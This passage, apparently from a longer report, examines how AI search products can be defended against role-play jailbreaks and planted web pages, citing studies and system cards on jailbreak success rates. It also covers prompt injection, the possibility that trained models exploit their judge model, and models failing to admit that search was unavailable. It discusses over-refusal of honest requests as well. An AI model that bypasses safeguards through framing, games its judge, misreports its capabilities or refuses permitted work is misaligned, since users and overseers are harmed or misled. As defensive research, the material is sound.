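The magicians' club could stop the retired magician at four points: when the request arrives, when the model writes a search query, when the pages come back, and when the answer is ready. Role-play affects these checks differently because each is applied to a different part of the exchange. A check on the request covers the whole scene about the apprentice, while a check on a web page may not include it. Every check also hinders some honest users, such as a playwright whose scene would not have revealed the trick.

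### Judging the request beneath its frame

General-purpose models are often poor at detecting harmful requests that are framed as something else. When Xu and colleagues used such models as filters, about half of the disguised requests got through.

Developers can train a model on disguised requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this training in which attacker models write jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half of the prompts in each test come from an attacker whose work OpenAI kept out of the training data, so the model can't pass just by recognising a familiar style.

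In its cybersecurity tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The gap may overstate the progress because, as OpenAI acknowledges in the system card, the attackers wrote their prompts to beat earlier GPT models. OpenAI also sorts the results by subject, so they don't show how well Astra resists role-play.

Another of OpenAI's tests is closer to how people use role-play, since a user can build up a character over many messages. The attacker reads each reply and adjusts its approach, and the model passes only if none of the attacker's n attempts gets harmful help. By this standard, the club's product would fail if the user got the secret on the twentieth try. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test.

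A fraudster posing as a teacher may send the same text as an honest teacher, so a product can treat them differently only by using information from outside the request. One OpenAI safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations. The company also trained Astra to apply stricter limits to users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk.

If the product also considers the user's history, the earlier rule for when to refuse uses P(malicious | x, h) instead of P(malicious | x), where x is the text of the request and h is the history. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who send a request mean harm, but 1 in 10 of those with a suspicious history do. If helping a malicious user does 50 times as much damage as refusing an honest one, the product should answer people in general under this rule but refuse those with a suspicious history. Nine in ten of the people it refuses would still be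 honest, and an attacker could get around the rule by opening a new account.

### Training the model to search safely

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, tried to teach models to search without weakening their safety behaviour. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning on a mixture of 79,168 ordinary questions and 12,204 prompts from WildTeaming, a collection of jailbreaks. A correct answer to an ordinary question earned one point. For the jailbreaks, leaving aside a penalty for bad formatting, the reward was:

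reward = 0.5 × (A + 0.01 × Σ 0.9^(t−1) × vₜ)

- A is −1.5 if the answer is unsafe. Otherwise it is a helpfulness score from 1 for a bare refusal to 4 for a full and safe answer.
- vₜ is +1 if the model's search query number t is safe and −3.5 if it is unsafe. The sum covers at most three queries.

A judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave the verdicts. If the club used this scheme, a model that searched for the history of stage magic and then suggested a way to write the scene without revealing the secret might earn 0.5 × (3 + 0.01), or about 1.5. A model that searched for the method and revealed it would earn 0.5 × (−1.5 − 0.035), or about −0.77.

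Zhan and colleagues compared the result with versions of the same models trained only to answer questions correctly. The table shows the share of harmful outputs on three sets of harmful requests. The first two sets are mostly plain requests, and the third, WildTeaming, contains 500 jailbreaks, many of which use role-play.

| Model and training | Redteaming Resistance Benchmark | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
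|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, accuracy only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% |
| 7B, SafeSearch | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 3B, accuracy only | 51.4% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| 3B, SafeSearch | 14.3% | 15.0% | 48.9% |

The larger model's harmful outputs fell by more than 90% on every set. The smaller model's fell by about three-quarters on openly harmful requests but by only 45% on jailbreaks, which disguise the harmful request. The 7B model kept its accuracy on ordinary questions, answering 54.9% of one set of trivia questions correctly with either kind of training.

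The jailbreak test prompts were new to the models, but they came from the same collection as the training prompts. OpenAI's held-out attacker is a stricter test, because a user may invent a new kind of character that doesn't resemble anything in WildTeaming.

The choice of judge is also a problem because GPT-OSS-20B supplied the rewards in training and then scored the test, so the models may have learned to exploit its mistakes. When Zhan and colleagues rescored the 7B model with Claude Sonnet 4, which agreed with human labels more often, the reductions were 79% to 85%. On the jailbreaks, harmful outputs fell from 91.5% to 15.7%. That is still a large improvement, but the final rate is about eight times the one measured with GPT-OSS-20B.

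The models seem to have learned mainly to search less when a request was harmful. The 7B model trained for accuracy searched for 62.5% of the WildTeaming prompts, and the SafeSearch version for 8.5%. The rule about queries still helped. Without it, harmful outputs rose from 0.2% to 5.8% on StrongREJECT, but only from 1.9% to 3.6% on jailbreaks. The smaller effect on jailbreaks makes sense if they work mostly on the model itself. The original 7B model gave harmful outputs for 81.7% of the WildTeaming prompts without search and 83.9% with it. On StrongREJECT, adding search almost doubled the rate, from 14.3% to 27.3%.

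It is unclear how well the training would work on the open web. The models in these experiments searched a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which has fewer practical instructions for doing harm than the open web does. It probably lacks a hobbyist's complete guide to the sawing trick, for example. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the open web could produce failures that their test did not.

### Filtering pages and warning the model

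A company that builds on someone else's model may not be able to train it, but it can add filters. Zhan and colleagues tried two on the 7B model trained for accuracy. Blocking unsafe queries reduced harmful outputs on the jailbreaks from 87.3% to 84.7%, and removing unsafe documents reduced them to 85.7%. The filters did little better on StrongREJECT, where the rate fell from 36.3% to 31.1% with query blocking and 35.2% with document removal. Role-play can succeed even when these filters work correctly, because the model can still answer from memory or turn safe documents into an unsafe answer.

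Filtering looks more useful against false or manipulative pages. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with the same name, tested search agents on 300 harmless queries, with one unreliable page planted among the real results for each. An agent failed if its answer passed on the page's misinformation, followed its hidden instructions or did other harm the page was written to cause. Because the user never attacks the agent, the test provides no direct evidence about jailbreaks.

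Dong and colleagues first tried adding a reminder to the model's instructions that some websites might be unreliable, but found this largely ineffective. Having GPT-4.1-mini screen the pages beforehand cut the failure rate by about half, although it detected only 44.2% of the planted pages. When the same model wrote the answers itself, it failed on up to 90.5% of the queries. So it could detect some bad pages when that was its only task, but it often relied on them when answering a question.

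Role-play would probably weaken a reminder further, because an instruction to doubt the sources conflicts with playing the infallible tour guide. A separate screening model that isn't given the conversation would avoid this conflict. But it would check whether pages are reliable, so it would let through an accurate page about a forbidden subject.

Searching more can also help a model notice a planted false page by giving it more chances to compare the page with other sources. In one set-up, GPT-4.1-mini failed on 49.9% of queries when Dong and colleagues required it to run three searches, and on 36.7% when they required nine. When the model could decide how often to search, its failure rate stayed around 74%, whatever the limit on searches.

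Yang and colleagues found the opposite for harmful requests, where forcing more searches weakened refusals. The two studies used different models and measured different failures, but a developer who makes a product search more to improve its factuality should check whether this makes it less safe. Separated fetching may reduce the damage for pages that a user pastes in.

### Checking the answer and its links

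Luo and colleagues built a defence, running on GPT-4.1, that checks the search product's answer after it is written. It first reads the answer and adds warnings or safer alternatives where it finds signs of phishing, malware, scams, spam, fake news or illegal content. It then passes each cited link to a detector. They say an answer has a "main risk" if it cites a malicious link without warning the user, and they count the defence as successful if it adds a warning.

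They tried three detectors. PhishLLM looks for sites that imitate known brands. HtmlLLM, their own design, uses GPT-4.1 to examine a page's address and code. XGBoost is a conventional classifier that uses 15 features, such as the length of the address and the age of the domain. The table shows the results on 46 risky answers and on 204 links tested separately.

| Detector | Risky answers fixed, of 46 | Malicious links caught, of 83 | Harmless links flagged, of 121 |
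|---|---|---|---|
| None (instructions only) | 17 (37.0%) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| PhishLLM | 12 (26.1%) | 2 | 7 |
| HtmlLLM | 36 (78.3%) | 67 | 13 |
| XGBoost | 46 (100%) | 83 | 83 |

XGBoost's perfect score is misleading because it flagged 166 of the 204 links, including more than two-thirds of the harmless ones. Luo and colleagues consider HtmlLLM the best overall. It wrongly flagged 10.7% of harmless links, and their estimate that the defence loses about 10.7% of the available information apparently comes from this figure.

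For ordinary users, a much higher proportion of warnings would be false than in this test, because 41% of the test links were malicious. Dong and colleagues found that 4.3% of results in a large sample came from content farms and similar low-quality sites. If, for illustration, 40 links in 1,000 were malicious, HtmlLLM would catch about 32 of them and flag about 103 harmless ones at the rates in the test, so roughly three in four warnings would be false.

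The defence is also designed for users who are potential victims. It keeps the original answer and adds a warning, which helps someone about to download a fake app. But a user who has set up a role-play to get a harmful page already knows what the link is for and can ignore the warning. HtmlLLM would also miss many of the pages that create a citation risk in jailbreak studies. It is instructed not to flag a page only for discussing a sensitive subject, so the hobbyist's guide would pass.

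The frame doesn't affect the link detectors, because they examine the page, not the conversation. It could affect the part of the program that reads the user's query and the answer, much as a thriller scene misled the small chat models that Gao tested as judges. Academic prose may also hide harm from a trained classifier, as it may have done with Llama Guard in Chen and colleagues' tests.

Nawal and colleagues ran a filter on finished answers that caught most of the harmful ones but also blocked many safe ones. They tested it only on plain requests. A more capable checker might make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Zhan and colleagues compared three checkers' judgements with human safety labels on 192 outputs, a third of them responses to WildTeaming jailbreaks. Llama Guard 4 agreed with the labels on 78.1% of outputs, GPT-OSS-20B on 89.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 94.3%. These overall rates don't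 separate missed harm from false alarms, and running a large model on every answer would cost more and take longer.

Checking that the cited pages support an answer keeps it accurate only if the pages are true. In 2025, Luo and colleagues built a website about an invented species. They then made a copy of the site, changed some of the facts and labelled the copy the only reliable source. When they asked about the species on Perplexity using eight different models, all eight treated the copy as authentic and warned users about the original. Comparing the answers with their source would have found nothing wrong, and switching to another company's model would not have helped.

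### What companies test and publish

Companies usually combine several of these checks, so the most useful figure would be how often a jailbreak gets past the whole product with search switched on. Published tests tend to be narrower. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra card on the model directly, without the classifiers and other safeguards in ChatGPT, and neither test is described as using web search. The product should therefore be harder to jailbreak than the tested model, unless search weakens it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also covers refusals by the underlying model, and its tests use single requests, which leave out role-play that builds up over a conversation.

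When OpenAI tests models on outside content, it mostly treats that content as the source of the attack. In its tests of prompt injection from outside sources, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. The security company Gray Swan estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0%. OpenAI has dropped an older injection test called "Search and Function-Calling" because recent models do so well on it. These results are good news for people who use search products, but the tests don't measure what happens when the user supplies the role-play and the web page is genuine.

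The card also includes a simple factuality test, in which OpenAI gave models a task that needed search while the search tool was unavailable, then checked whether they admitted that they couldn't search. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra. Role-play could make the test harder, because a model playing an all-knowing expert would have to break character to admit that the search had failed.

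Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two products use the same model. Fable 5, the version for general release, has classifiers that guard against help with cyberattacks and dangerous biology. In June 2026, Anthropic described its cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. For the later Fable 5.1, it reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Both statements concern specialised and very dangerous requests. A story that spreads a false claim about sunscreen would probably not trigger these classifiers.

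Google (2026) describes red teaming both its models and its products, which means that testers deliberately try to make them fail. Google also uses safety filters outside the model and changes the model's instructions in some situations. But its model cards are organised by model. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, listed Gemini 4 Argon but not AI Mode, AI Overviews or Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google offers to AI Mode subscribers. Google may publish results for those products elsewhere.

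A model card is an even weaker guide to a product such as Perplexity, which has combined its own search system with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Product safeguards can also change without a new model, as Copilot's apparently did in late 2023.

### Honest requests that get refused

Defences can also wrongly refuse requests for stories, lessons and research. Zhan and colleagues measured part of this problem with 300 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look dangerous. The 7B model trained only for accuracy refused 1.0% of them, and the SafeSearch version refused 12.1%. SafeSearch training removed most harmful outputs, but it also made the model refuse about 33 more of the 300 requests.

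Rewarding helpful answers kept the model from refusing many more harmless prompts. Without that part of the reward, it refused 27.3% of the OR-Bench prompts. It was no safer on plain harmful requests, which means many of the extra refusals did not improve safety.

Some of the refusals were also partial. In one OR-Bench request, a user wanted harmless compounds that would imitate a dangerous reaction in a YouTube video. The SafeSearch model declined but offered to suggest safe alternatives with an impressive visual effect. This counted as a refusal on the benchmark, though Zhan and colleagues considered it arguably helpful. A novelist or teacher might be satisfied with such an alternative, or might find that it didn't suit the scene or lesson.

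The 12.1% covers a mixture of requests, and Zhan and colleagues don't give separate rates for fiction, teaching and research. Disguised requests may get less help. On the 1-to-4 scale, the SafeSearch model's safe answers averaged 2.69 on the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark and 2.16 on WildTeaming, the latter close to the score for a refusal with some safety advice. If the model has learned to give less help whenever a request includes an elaborate scene, honest writers would get less help too. But the two sets also contain different requests, which may explain the difference instead.

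Companies publish fewer figures on these drawbacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol while handling harmful ones more safely. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports a change of −0.08% in unjustified refusals from the previous model. It doesn't give the starting rate, so the model could be wrongly refusing 1% of borderline requests or 20%.

A model's low refusal rate can also leave out requests that its classifiers block. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 very rarely over-refused when it tested them on ordinary subjects covered by its usage policy. But when it released Fable 5, it said it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and harmless requests would sometimes trigger the classifiers. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5.

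In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions made the product switch to the weaker Opus 4.8. For a biology teacher, an answer from a weaker model is better than a refusal, but a test that counts only refusals would miss the loss in quality.

Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, a guide for developers, lists delay, expense and over-blocking among the drawbacks of such filters. These add up when a product uses several. If the checks make independent mistakes, then:

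harmful requests that get through = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

honest requests blocked = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ)

Three checks that each miss 20% of harmful requests and wrongly block 5% of honest ones would together let through 0.8% of harmful requests but block 14.3% of honest ones.

Role-play makes the first figure too optimistic, because one convincing scene can mislead several checks that all read the same conversation. If the three checks always missed the same requests, 20% would still get through. A developer can make the mistakes more independent by hiding the user's scene from some of the checks. A program that reads only the finished answer can't be misled by the scene with the magician and his apprentice. But it also doesn't have the context showing that a con man's speech belongs to a novel, so it may block an honest writer whose request the first check correctly allowed.
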